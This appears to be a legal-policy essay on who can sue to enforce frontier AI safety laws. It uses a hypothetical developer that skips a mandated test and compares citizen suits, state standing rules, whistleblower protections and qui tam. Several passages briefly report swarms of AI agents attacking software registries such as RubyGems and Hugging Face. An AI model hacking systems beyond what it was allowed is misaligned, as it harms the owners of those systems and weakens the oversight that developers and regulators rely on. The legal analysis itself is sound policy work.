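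Suppose Tarn trains a model without the registration the law requires, and gas turbines at its data centre pollute the air next door. A neighbour who breathes the exhaust has a present injury, and an order to stop the unlawful training run might reduce it. Tarn would reply that it would use the same computers for something else, so the pollution would continue. The neighbour would also need a law that lets her sue over the missing registration, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't.

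### The state-court route

Hunt made his task harder by suing in federal court. He cited Hawaii decisions that he said gave standing to people with technical expertise and a long involvement in a public issue, but the judge answered that anyone suing in her court had to meet the stricter federal standard.

Four nonprofits avoided that standard by suing in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that they are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to block them from developing AI models. Suing five developers partly answers the objection that stopping OpenAI would leave its competitors free to continue, but the case doesn't cover developers in China and elsewhere.

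The nonprofits rely on the Unfair Competition Law, so each must show that it lost money or property. California courts are more generous on this point than federal courts. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, if it didn't do so merely to prepare a lawsuit. The kind of spending that did not establish standing in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* may therefore be enough in San Francisco. The developers can argue that campaigning against AI in general is not a response to any particular unfair practice of theirs.

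The developers might try to move the case to federal court. If they then argued that the nonprofits lacked federal standing, the judge would ordinarily have to send the case back to the state court in San Francisco instead of dismissing it.

State attorneys general are asking for similar orders. In September, Florida asked the judge in its case against OpenAI to forbid the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. That request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They want the court to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. A judge who grants that order will have to decide what counts as proof that OpenAI can ensure this.

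## Can a statute give private citizens the right to sue developers?

When the Hawaii judge dismissed Hunt's case against OpenAI, she pointed out that Congress had given the claimants in *Massachusetts v. EPA* a right to sue, and that Hunt had no similar right. A legislature can create one, as Congress did first in the Clean Air Act of 1970 and then in most major federal environmental laws. In federal court the claimant must still show an injury, so a federal statute solves only part of the nurse's problem. States have more freedom, and some have used it in ways that a frontier AI law could copy or should avoid.

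### How a citizen suit works

Under the Clean Water Act, a factory needs a permit that limits what it may discharge. It must measure its discharges and report the results to the government, and the public can read the reports. A neighbour can therefore often use the factory's own reports to prove a breach.

Under the Clean Water Act, a citizen who wants to sue a factory over water pollution must first notify the factory, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency, then wait 60 days. During that time, the factory can fix the problem, or either government can sue. If either government diligently pursues a case in court, the act bars her own suit, although she can join the government's case if it is in federal court. Otherwise, she can ask a judge for an injunction and a civil penalty, which since January 2025 has been up to $68,445 per day for each violation. The penalty goes to the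 US Treasury. If she wins, the judge can order the factory to pay her lawyers and experts.

The Clean Air Act works in much the same way, with a maximum penalty of $124,426 a day. A judge can also direct up to $100,000 of the penalty to a project that benefits public health or the environment.

These cases can take more than a decade and lead to large penalties. Two environmental groups sued ExxonMobil in 2010 over air pollution from its complex in Baytown, Texas. The trial judge eventually set the penalty at $14.25 million, and the full federal appeals court in New Orleans left it in place in December 2024.

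The two acts treat past violations differently. In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court held that citizens can't sue under the Clean Water Act over violations that are wholly in the past. Congress later allowed such suits under the Clean Air Act if the violation was repeated. Tarn would argue that its breach ended when it released the model. A drafter should add a sentence to the statute that rules out this argument.

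### The man who stopped fishing

The leading case on standing in these suits is *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). Laidlaw ran a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina and exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. When environmental groups gave notice that they intended to sue, Laidlaw asked the state to sue it instead, and Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The state and the company settled for $100,000 on the last day before the groups could file. The trial judge decided this was not diligent prosecution, let the groups' case continue, and eventually imposed a penalty of $405,800.

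The judge also found no proof that the discharges had harmed the environment. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that the groups had standing anyway, because standing depends on injury to the claimant, not to the river. One of their members, Kenneth Lee Curtis, lived half a mile from the plant. He wanted to fish and swim in the river, as he had as a teenager, but stayed away because he thought it was polluted. The Court found his concern reasonable and accepted the lost use of the river as an injury. It added that a penalty paid to the government could redress the injury by deterring further violations.

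This ruling would help a claimant against an AI developer, because she wouldn't have to prove that the breach had damaged anything and could ask for a penalty even though she wouldn't receive the money. But Curtis had given up a particular place that he used, and the nurse in Fresno has no such place. In *Clapper*, the surveillance case, the Supreme Court distinguished *Laidlaw* because nobody there disputed the discharges into the river, so the only issue was whether the members' fear was reasonable. Tarn's release involves no similar discharge into anything the nurse uses.

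Some people can show a concrete injury, much as people who use a polluted river can. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack that forced RubyGems, a registry of software packages, to pause new signups. Independent researchers linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI has said that it is investigating. If agents kept probing the registry, its operator could point to a present intrusion on something it owns. That would support a suit over a duty to contain agents, but not one over a developer's failure to run a biological weapons test.

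A customer might do better there. Suppose a hospital paid for Tarn's model because Tarn had promised an outside test. The hospital could argue that it overpaid for an untested product, which is an ordinary financial loss. A dispute about the price of software is an odd way to police pandemic risk, but the hospital could ask for the same order as the nurse.

A statute could also give citizens a right to information. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a manufacturer had failed for years to file reports on its toxic chemicals, then filed them all when an environmental group sent notice that it intended to sue. The Supreme Court dismissed the group's suit because nothing it asked for would remedy the past harm. A claimant has a better case if the document still has not been filed. In *FEC v. Akins*, voters had standing to seek information that a statute entitled them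 to see.

Congress could therefore require developers to publish a summary of every mandatory test and give the public a right to read it. If Tarn published no summary because it had run no test, the nurse could sue for one. After *TransUnion* she would probably also have to show that not having the summary affected her in some way, for instance because her hospital was deciding whether to use the model. This seems the best federal route for someone in her position, but a judge might only order Tarn to publish an admission that it had run no test, without ordering it to run one.

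### Which courts can do without an injury?

The federal standing test does not bind state courts. In *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), Arizona taxpayers and a teachers' association had challenged a state law on mineral leases. The Supreme Court thought they could not have brought the case in federal court, but said that state courts could hear it, even though it depended on federal law. The mining companies that lost in Arizona could then take the case to the Supreme Court because the ruling had harmed them. Likewise, the nurse could sue Tarn in state court without a personal injury, and if she won, Tarn could ask the Supreme Court to review any federal issue, such as preemption.

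Each state has its own rules on standing. Texas courts require an injury much as federal courts do, but North Carolina's Supreme Court held in 2021 that the legislature can let people sue without one.

California has tried the broadest version of this right. Until 2004, anybody could sue under its Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public. A small firm, the Trevor Law Group, used this right against thousands of businesses, many of them car repair shops, over minor breaches and offered to drop the cases for money. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires private claimants under that law to have lost money or property. The California Legislature could still let any resident sue under a different statute, such as SB 53, but it would have to explain why the same thing wouldn't happen again.

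Congress might also create a federal claim for people with no injury and send them to state court. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *TransUnion*, observed that state courts might become the only place to bring some federal claims. But the majority objected that uninjured private claimants are not accountable to the public, and that the Constitution gives the executive the job of choosing how to pursue violators. Developers could raise that objection against a federal claim in any court. A state claim avoids it, but Congress could override the state law. A draft bill that two House members circulated in June 2026 would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

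### Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. Any person can sue in the public interest after giving 60 days' notice, even if they were never exposed. The maximum penalty is $2,500 a day for each violation, and the claimant keeps a quarter of any penalty imposed.

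Two features are worth copying. First, the claimant must certify that she has consulted someone with relevant expertise, and must give the attorney general the supporting facts in confidence. Second, once she has shown an exposure, the business must prove that the exposure was too small to need a warning. This is sensible because the business knows more about its own product.

Claimants sent more than 5,000 notices under Proposition 65 in 2024. The law appears to change products. In a 2024 study, researchers led by the Silent Spring Institute, which studies chemicals and health, interviewed people at 32 companies, and 78% said the law had prompted them to reformulate. The study interviewed only companies willing to talk and did not measure whether health improved, but a manufacturer would plausibly rather change an ingredient than print a cancer warning.

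The usual complaints about California's Proposition 65 are that it mainly benefits lawyers, whose fees and costs have typically taken three-quarters or more of the settlement money, and that it produces warnings nobody reads. One group sued coffee companies for not warning customers about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when beans are roasted. In 2018 a judge ruled that the companies had to give the warning, but the state agency that lists the chemicals then exempted coffee. Frontier AI has so few developers that 5,000 notices a year is hard to imagine, but several hundred people might send notices about the same model.

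### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. A person whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or for actual losses if they are greater.

Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people sue over a violation of their rights without showing any further harm. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), an amusement park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without the required consent. The Illinois Supreme Court let his mother sue on his behalf although nobody had stolen or misused the print. Some of these claims fail the federal standing test, which requires a concrete injury, and the claimant then goes back to state court.

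Facebook settled a case for $650 million. Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet, couldn't afford to pay claimants in cash, so it agreed to give them a 23% stake in the company, worth roughly $52 million. A judge approved that settlement in March 2025.

Companies complain that the damages bear no relation to the harm. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that the restaurant chain White Castle violated the act every time an employee scanned a finger, and White Castle estimated that it might owe $17 billion. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind. Sony has avoided the problem by not selling its face-recognising robot dog in Illinois.

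Illinois's fingerprint law is the best precedent for suing over a breach that has hurt nobody, but it is hard to apply to AI developers. Each claimant under that law sues over her own fingerprint, so a court can identify and count the claimants. If a legislature awarded $1,000 to everyone whom Tarn's skipped test put at risk, all 39 million Californians would qualify, and Tarn would owe $39 billion for one missing test. A court order to run the test would help them far more than the money.

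### Texas's private ban on abortion

Texas SB 8, in force since September 2021, bans most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy. Texas officials cannot enforce it. Instead, almost anyone can sue a person who performs or assists a prohibited abortion, for at least $10,000 and legal fees. A defendant who wins can't recover fees.

The sponsors of SB 8, the Texas abortion law, left enforcement to private lawsuits to keep federal courts from blocking the law in advance. Someone who challenges a state law before it takes effect usually sues the official who would enforce it, and SB 8 had no such official. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to let clinics sue state judges, court clerks or the attorney general. It allowed a narrow claim against licensing officials, but that claim ended when the Texas Supreme Court ruled that those officials had no power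 to enforce the law either.

Hardly anybody sued under SB 8, yet clinics in Texas performed about half as many abortions in September 2021 as a year earlier, because few would risk an unlimited number of suits to find out whether they would win. One of the few defendants was a doctor who had publicly announced he had broken the law. In 2022 a Texas judge dismissed a stranger's case against him because the stranger had suffered no injury. A newer Texas law on abortion pills, in force since December 2025, raises the minimum award to $100,000, but a claimant with no connection to the pregnancy keeps only a tenth and must give the rest to charity.

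Many people object to SB 8 because of its subject, but its design is open to objection whatever the subject, because it pays strangers to sue over something that didn't affect them and makes it very hard to ask a court beforehand whether the law is valid. Other states can use the same design against other rights, as California did in 2022 with a law that lets private persons sue over illegal guns. An AI safety law doesn't need this design, because a state that believes its limit is lawful can let its attorney general enforce it and defend it in court. The threat of endless suits would also make a careful developer avoid lawful work close to the limit.

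### Would the AI bills help the nurse?

Several bills before Congress would let private persons sue AI developers. For comparison, the table also includes a state bill from New Jersey and a federal bill about personal data.

| Bill | Who could sue | Over what | Does it cover a breach without harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senate, September 2025) | Individuals, groups of individuals, US and state attorneys general | Harm from a defective product, a missing warning or a broken warranty | No |
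| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senate, October 2026) | US and state attorneys general, and probably hacking victims | Hacking by AI agents | Only for attorneys general, who could act on an attempt |
| CLAIM Act (House draft, October 2026) | Those harmed | Harm caused by a developer's agents | Apparently not |
| New Jersey A5607 (October 2026) | Harmed users of chatbots | Injury, and breaches of privacy and operating rules | No |
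| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (Senate) | Individuals | Use of their data without consent | Yes |

The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* quotes a sponsor of the bill, Senator Josh Hawley, comparing a harmful AI system to a defective toy car that injures a child. Claimants alleging a defective design would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. They could sue over harm that occurred before the law passed. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive claimants' rights or limit where they could sue, which would remove an obstacle Yu and Hutson found in federal cases.

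The act might even treat Tarn's promise of an outside test as a warranty, but the nurse could not sue until Tarn's model had harmed her. The act defines harm broadly, including financial loss, damage to reputation and psychological anguish. A Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn has much the same list, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Under either, a judge would have to decide whether her worry about a pandemic was anguish caused by Tarn's system, and most judges would probably decide it was not.

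Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, already lets a victim sue after losing at least $5,000, but it generally requires intentional conduct, as Dickinson Wright explain. That is difficult to prove against a company that didn't know what its agents were doing. The bill would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. It would also let attorneys general sue to stop an attempted hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

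This would suit Hugging Face much better than it would suit the nurse. It might also help groups like Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit that has sued OpenAI under California's hacking law. That law lets the owner of a computer or data sue over a loss, so an advocacy group has to show that it suffered one itself.

The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is still a discussion draft. Representative Lori Trahan released it on 7 October 2026 for the benefit of "those harmed", according to her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. This matters for victims of a rogue agent because, unlike customers, they usually have no contract with the company that made it. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down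 On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes a House draft from the same day, almost certainly this one, as a way to sue for damages.

New Jersey's bill comes closer to the Illinois model. Users harmed by a breach of its privacy and operating rules could claim $5,000 per violation if their actual damages were smaller, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. But the bill protects chatbot users, and neither house had passed it when that article was published.

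The data bill shows that some of the same senators will accept suits without proof of loss when it is clear who was wronged. Hawley introduced it with Senator Richard Blumenthal, who argued for "not relying on government enforcement alone" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*). A person whose data a company used without consent could recover at least $1,000 (PolicyRisk, *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*). None of these bills gives anyone a comparable claim over a skipped safety test.

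The pending bills may not pass. Bills that Congress has not enacted by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The incoming Democratic majorities are likely to press for AI legislation, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes its scope and timing as uncertain under a Republican president.

### A model clause

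A legislature that wanted to help the nurse could combine the parts of these laws that work. The clause below is written for a state statute because a state court can hear her case even if she has no injury. It takes its notice period and government priority from the Clean Water Act, and its certificate and burden of proof from Proposition 65. It omits the rewards that all three state laws offer claimants.

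A state statute could include a provision letting any resident sue a large frontier developer in state court for failing to publish a safety framework, file a required report, or complete a test required before release. The provision would not cover disputes over whether a test was good enough. A failure to complete a required test would continue until the developer completed it. The resident would have to give the developer and the attorney general 60 days' notice, or 10 days' notice if the developer had released a model without a required test. She would also have to certify that she had consulted a qualified person and give the attorney general her supporting facts. A suit by the attorney general would bar hers only while he pursued it diligently, and she could join his suit and object to a settlement. Within 10 days of a notice about a test, the developer would have to file a sworn statement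 of who ran it, when, and on which version of the model, with the tester's signed confirmation. The attorney general would have to publish the statement, which would answer every notice about that test. If the developer filed no statement, the court would have to presume that the test did not take place. The statement could not include test questions or results, and if the court needed to see them, the judge would have to examine them in private with a court-appointed expert. The court could order the developer to complete the missing step by a fixed date, and could suspend the model's release if the developer missed that date. Any penalty would go to the state, and a successful resident would recover reasonable legal fees but no damages. The court would have to approve any settlement, which could not include other payments to her or to a cause she chose.

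The shorter notice period has a precedent in the Clean Water Act, which lets citizens sue immediately after giving notice of certain violations, including those of its toxic pollutant standards. To see why the length matters, suppose Tarn releases its model on 1 March, hoping for a two-month lead, and the nurse sends her notice on 4 March. A 60-day wait would keep her from suing until 3 May, after the two months had passed, while a 10-day wait would let her sue by the middle of March.

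She would need some reason to suspect Tarn, such as a gap in the risk summary that SB 53 requires it to publish with each release. If the summary doesn't mention an outside laboratory, a biosecurity researcher could tell her that this is unusual and support her certificate. She wouldn't need a leaked document or a scientific opinion on the model.

Tarn then has to produce one page. If the test took place, the page ends the dispute at almost no expense, so the clause is also of little use to a rival that wants to cause trouble before a release. If the test didn't take place, Tarn can admit it, stay silent and face the presumption, or lie under oath and hope that the laboratory lies too. The nurse never sees a question that might draw dangerous answers from the model, and in most cases the judge wouldn't need to either.

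Suppose Tarn admits the breach and the attorney general does nothing. The judge might order Tarn to complete the test by 30 April. Until then the model would stay on sale, so Tarn could keep most of its lead. A stricter clause would suspend the release immediately. That would suit a rule meant to find out whether a model is dangerous before people can use it, but it would also let a resident take a widely used product off the market within weeks without any evidence of danger. Developers want much tighter limits on this power. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, only the Department of Commerce could seek a halt, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of catastrophe, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The model clause takes a middle course by allowing a suspension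 only after the developer has ignored a court's deadline, and letting the developer end it by running the test.

The attorney general might also do what South Carolina did in *Laidlaw* and settle with Tarn for a small sum during the notice period. Section 4 would let the nurse ask the judge to find that the attorney general had not been diligent. But the lack of diligence in *Laidlaw* was unusually blatant, and judges generally give government lawyers the benefit of the doubt.

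On the facts of Tarn's case, the nurse would lose because the clause covers only tests that the act itself requires, and Tarn promised the outside test in its own framework. For the nurse to win, the California Legislature would have to write that test into law or extend the clause to developers' own promises. If it extended the clause, Tarn's lawyers would advise the company to make no promises, leaving the nurse nothing to enforce.

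The clause also doesn't guard against an inadequate test. Tarn could pay a friendly laboratory to ask the model three easy questions, file a truthful statement and go ahead with the release. Only the attorney general could challenge that, unless the act also specified who was qualified to run the test and what it had to cover.

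## Should employees be able to enforce the limits?

If Tarn paid a friendly laboratory to ask its model three easy questions, Tarn's own staff would be the people most likely to know. Outsiders may not even know whose system has attacked them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before it knew OpenAI was responsible, and that OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later. That attack at least left traces on another company's servers, whereas a skipped test leaves none outside the developer.

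### What SB 53 does for a whistleblower

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At Tarn, that includes the biologist who was supposed to arrange the outside test. It probably excludes a product manager who read the email cancelling the test. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former staff.

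The biologist can report a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if Tarn has broken no law. She needs only reasonable cause to believe what she reports. She can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list leaves out journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives developers' own incident reports. The product manager would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report unlawful conduct to a government agency but generally not those who report a lawful danger.

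Tarn can't use a contract to stop the biologist from making these reports. If it dismisses her, she can sue, and she only has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. Tarn must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If there is reasonable cause to believe that Tarn retaliated, a judge can grant her a temporary injunction, which stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the judge can make Tarn pay her legal fees.

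These protections cover the employee's job. She could win her retaliation case and return to work while the untested model is still on sale, because SB 53 gives the judge in that case no power to order the test.

Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee who made the report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone accused in the report. Anonymity won't help much if only a few people knew about the problem, such as a cancelled test. From January 2027, the attorney general must send the Legislature and governor an annual summary of the employee reports he has reviewed. The summary should show whether employees use the law, but he doesn't have to explain what he did about each report.

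### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap. It protects more people than SB 53 does because it covers former employees and many independent contractors.

Illinois largely copied California's rules, but covered employees can also report to the state's emergency management agency. The version of the act that passed the state Senate also bans retaliation against any employee who discloses a breach in good faith, without limiting whom the employee may tell, so an employee might argue that it protects a disclosure to a newspaper. The whistleblower rules take effect in January 2027, a year before developers have to publish a framework. As in California, only the attorney general can sue for the safety penalty.

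The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers. Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and legal fees, and an employer could not force the dispute into arbitration.

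A breach of SB 53 alone would not count as an "AI violation" under the federal bill, because the first part of that definition covers only violations of federal law. The second part covers a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, which might include Tarn's skipped test. But the bill would not let the whistleblower force Tarn to run the test. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

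### How a whistleblower sues for the government

The False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, is the main American *qui tam* statute. It lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government.

The whistleblower, called the relator, files a complaint under seal, so neither the public nor the defendant can see it. She also gives the Justice Department her evidence. The department has at least 60 days to investigate, and judges often extend this by a year or more. The department can then join the case and take the lead, or decline and let her continue alone. A losing defendant pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The relator usually receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government joined, and 25% to 30% if it didn't.

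Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 False Claims Act suits in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B*. Whistleblower suits, including those from earlier years, produced more than $5.3 billion of the year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. That total was unusually high, at more than double the ten-year average, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026).

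Suits that the government declined to join brought in $2.29 billion, according to *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, by the advocacy group TAF Coalition. The group's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) notes that the total for the year includes judgments under appeal, among them $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen. The government had declined to join the Janssen case, so most of the $2.29 billion probably depends on one judgment that the company may never have to pay. This makes the figure weaker evidence that relators can succeed without the government.

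The act could already apply to Tarn if the government were a customer. Suppose the Pentagon pays $200 million for the model after Tarn falsely certifies that an outside laboratory tested it, and a court finds that the untested model was worth $40 million less. Tarn would owe $120 million, and the biologist would receive between $18 million and $30 million if the Justice Department joined her case. She would have to show that the lie mattered to the Pentagon's decision to pay. If the Pentagon learned about the missing test and kept paying, Tarn would have a good defence. She could not use the act if Tarn sold the model only to the public.

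### Why a relator has standing

In *Vermont Agency v. Stevens* (2000), a former lawyer for Vermont's environmental agency accused it of overcharging the federal government for staff time. The Supreme Court held that his hope of a reward did not give him standing, because a bet on a case doesn't give the gambler a stake in it either. He had standing because Congress had assigned him part of the government's claim for damages, and a person who receives a claim can rely on the injury behind it. The Court also noted that *qui tam* suits were common when the Constitution was written. (Stevens still lost, because the act didn't let relators sue a state.)

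Unlike fraud against the government, a skipped safety test costs the government no money. In *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010), a patent lawyer sued a clothing company for marking bow ties with expired patent numbers, under a statute that offered half the fine to anyone who sued. The federal appeals court for patent cases held that a breach of federal law was itself an injury to the United States, and that the lawyer could sue based on that injury. If other courts agreed, Congress could let an employee sue over a skipped test even if the government had lost no money. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

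*Stevens* left open whether *qui tam* suits violate Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, accused medical companies of exaggerating patients' illnesses to collect more from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. The government declined to join her suit, and in 2024 a federal judge dismissed it, holding that a relator exercises the power of a federal officer without being properly appointed. The ruling was the first of its kind and drew on concerns that three Supreme Court justices had raised in an earlier case, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026).

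An appeals court unanimously overturned that ruling on 1 September 2026, holding that relators are not officers. It sent the case back to the trial judge to decide whether *qui tam* takes away the president's executive power or his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed (Morgan Lewis, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions*, 2026). The court didn't decide whether the government keeps enough control over relators (Akerman, *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer*, 2026). Similar challenges were pending in two other appeals courts in September (Dinsmore, *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*).

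Under the False Claims Act, the government can settle a relator's case or have it dismissed over her objection. Those powers help defend the act against the Article II challenge, but in a federal AI law they would also let an administration that wanted to protect Tarn end the biologist's suit. A state law avoids the problem because Article II does not apply to the states.

### Collecting the state's penalties, or selling it a tip

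California has let employees sue for the state's penalties since 2004. Under its Private Attorneys General Act, an employee who has suffered a breach of the Labor Code notifies the employer and the state's labour agency. If the agency doesn't take the case within about two months, she can sue for penalties on behalf of herself and her colleagues. Since a 2024 reform, the state has kept 65% of the penalties and the employees have shared 35%. In one of the largest cases, Walmart agreed in 2018 to pay $65 million over claims that it had denied its cashiers seats.

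The act doesn't cover SB 53's safety duties, which are in the Business and Professions Code. But SB 53's whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code, so Tarn's employees could probably use the act to challenge an unlawful confidentiality agreement. In 2023, Google agreed to pay $27 million to settle a case under the act over confidentiality rules that allegedly stopped staff from reporting wrongdoing. Tarn would owe much less, because SB 53 protects so few of its employees. The standard penalty is $100 per employee for each pay period, so an unlawful agreement covering 50 safety staff for a year of 26 pay periods would cost Tarn $130,000.

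The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays for information instead. A whistleblower whose tip leads to penalties above $1 million receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. She doesn't need standing because she doesn't sue, but she also can't go to court over the breach if the SEC ignores her. By September 2024, the programme had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Tarn's biologist might qualify if Tarn had told investors that the test took place.

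| System | What the employee can do | If the government does nothing | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Report, and sue over retaliation | The safety breach goes unpunished | None |
| False Claims Act | Sue for the federal government over fraud | She can continue alone | 15–30% |
| Private Attorneys General Act | Sue for the state's Labor Code penalties | She can sue | Part of the employees' 35% |
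| SEC awards | Send a tip | She has no case of her own over the breach | 10–30% |

### Would rewards work at a frontier developer?

SB 53's penalty is too small to support a useful reward. If the biologist received 30% of the $1 million maximum, she would get $300,000. A senior employee of a frontier developer could easily have several million dollars in unvested shares, which she would lose if the company dismissed her. Under the FRONTIER Act, Tarn might owe $200 million after 200 days, and a 15% reward would be $30 million, which might well persuade her to risk her career.

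But daily penalties would reward her for waiting. Each day of silence would add $150,000 to her share while the public used an untested model. The SEC reduces awards to people who delay unreasonably. An AI law should go further and exclude penalties that build up more than, say, two weeks after she learns of the breach.

Developers can also threaten shares that employees have already earned. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing staff who refused to promise not to criticise it. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused even though he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and it released former staff from the promise. Grassley has cited AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for his bill, according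 to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. SB 53 bars contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting to the authorities. It should also expressly forbid developers to cancel, delay or refuse to buy back employees' shares because they reported.

Military secrets are harder to handle. In the 1990s an engineer, Nira Schwartz, brought a *qui tam* suit accusing the defence contractor TRW of faking test results for a missile-defence system. A judge dismissed the suit in 2003 after the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court if disclosure would endanger national security. If Tarn skipped a test on a model it was building for the Pentagon, the biologist's suit could end the same way. SB 53 might not protect her report either, because it makes an exception where it conflicts with a federal contract.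 She would need a federal official with security clearance to receive the report and act on it, and an award for information would suit her better than a right to sue.

Rewards also attract people with nothing useful to offer. In the 2024 fiscal year, two people sent the SEC more than 14,000 of its roughly 25,000 tips. After courts made suits over false patent markings more lucrative, claimants filed hundreds of them, and in 2011 Congress took away the public's right to sue for that penalty. Most of those claimants were outsiders who could find an expired patent number on a product in a shop. An AI law could avoid this by limiting rewards to current and former staff and contractors with first-hand knowledge. Keeping the complaint sealed would also stop a weak claim from damaging the developer before anyone had checked it.

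A state could combine these systems by letting the biologist file a sealed complaint with the attorney general and pursue the case alone if he declined. The process would have to be much faster than under the False Claims Act. Zafirov's case began in 2019, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes, and seven years later it was back before the trial judge. That delay is tolerable when the aim is to recover money, but Tarn's lead lasts two months. The attorney general might therefore get 10 days to decide, after which the biologist could ask the judge to order the test while the dispute over the penalty continued.

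## Can anyone make the executive enforce the limits, or obey them?

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is law. Tarn's biologist sends the Secretary of Commerce evidence that Tarn released a dangerous model without testing it, and the Secretary does nothing. The biologist would need a judge to order the Secretary to act, which American judges seldom do. They are much more willing to restrain an official who has used a power against somebody, because the person affected usually has an injury and a specific decision to challenge.

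### When an official does nothing

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs it had approved only for medical use, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they can't review a decision not to enforce. The Court reasoned that an agency with a limited staff has to choose among violations, and that it isn't using force against anybody when it declines to act.

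Congress can overcome this presumption by telling the agency when it must act. The Court also left open whether judges could step in if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties.

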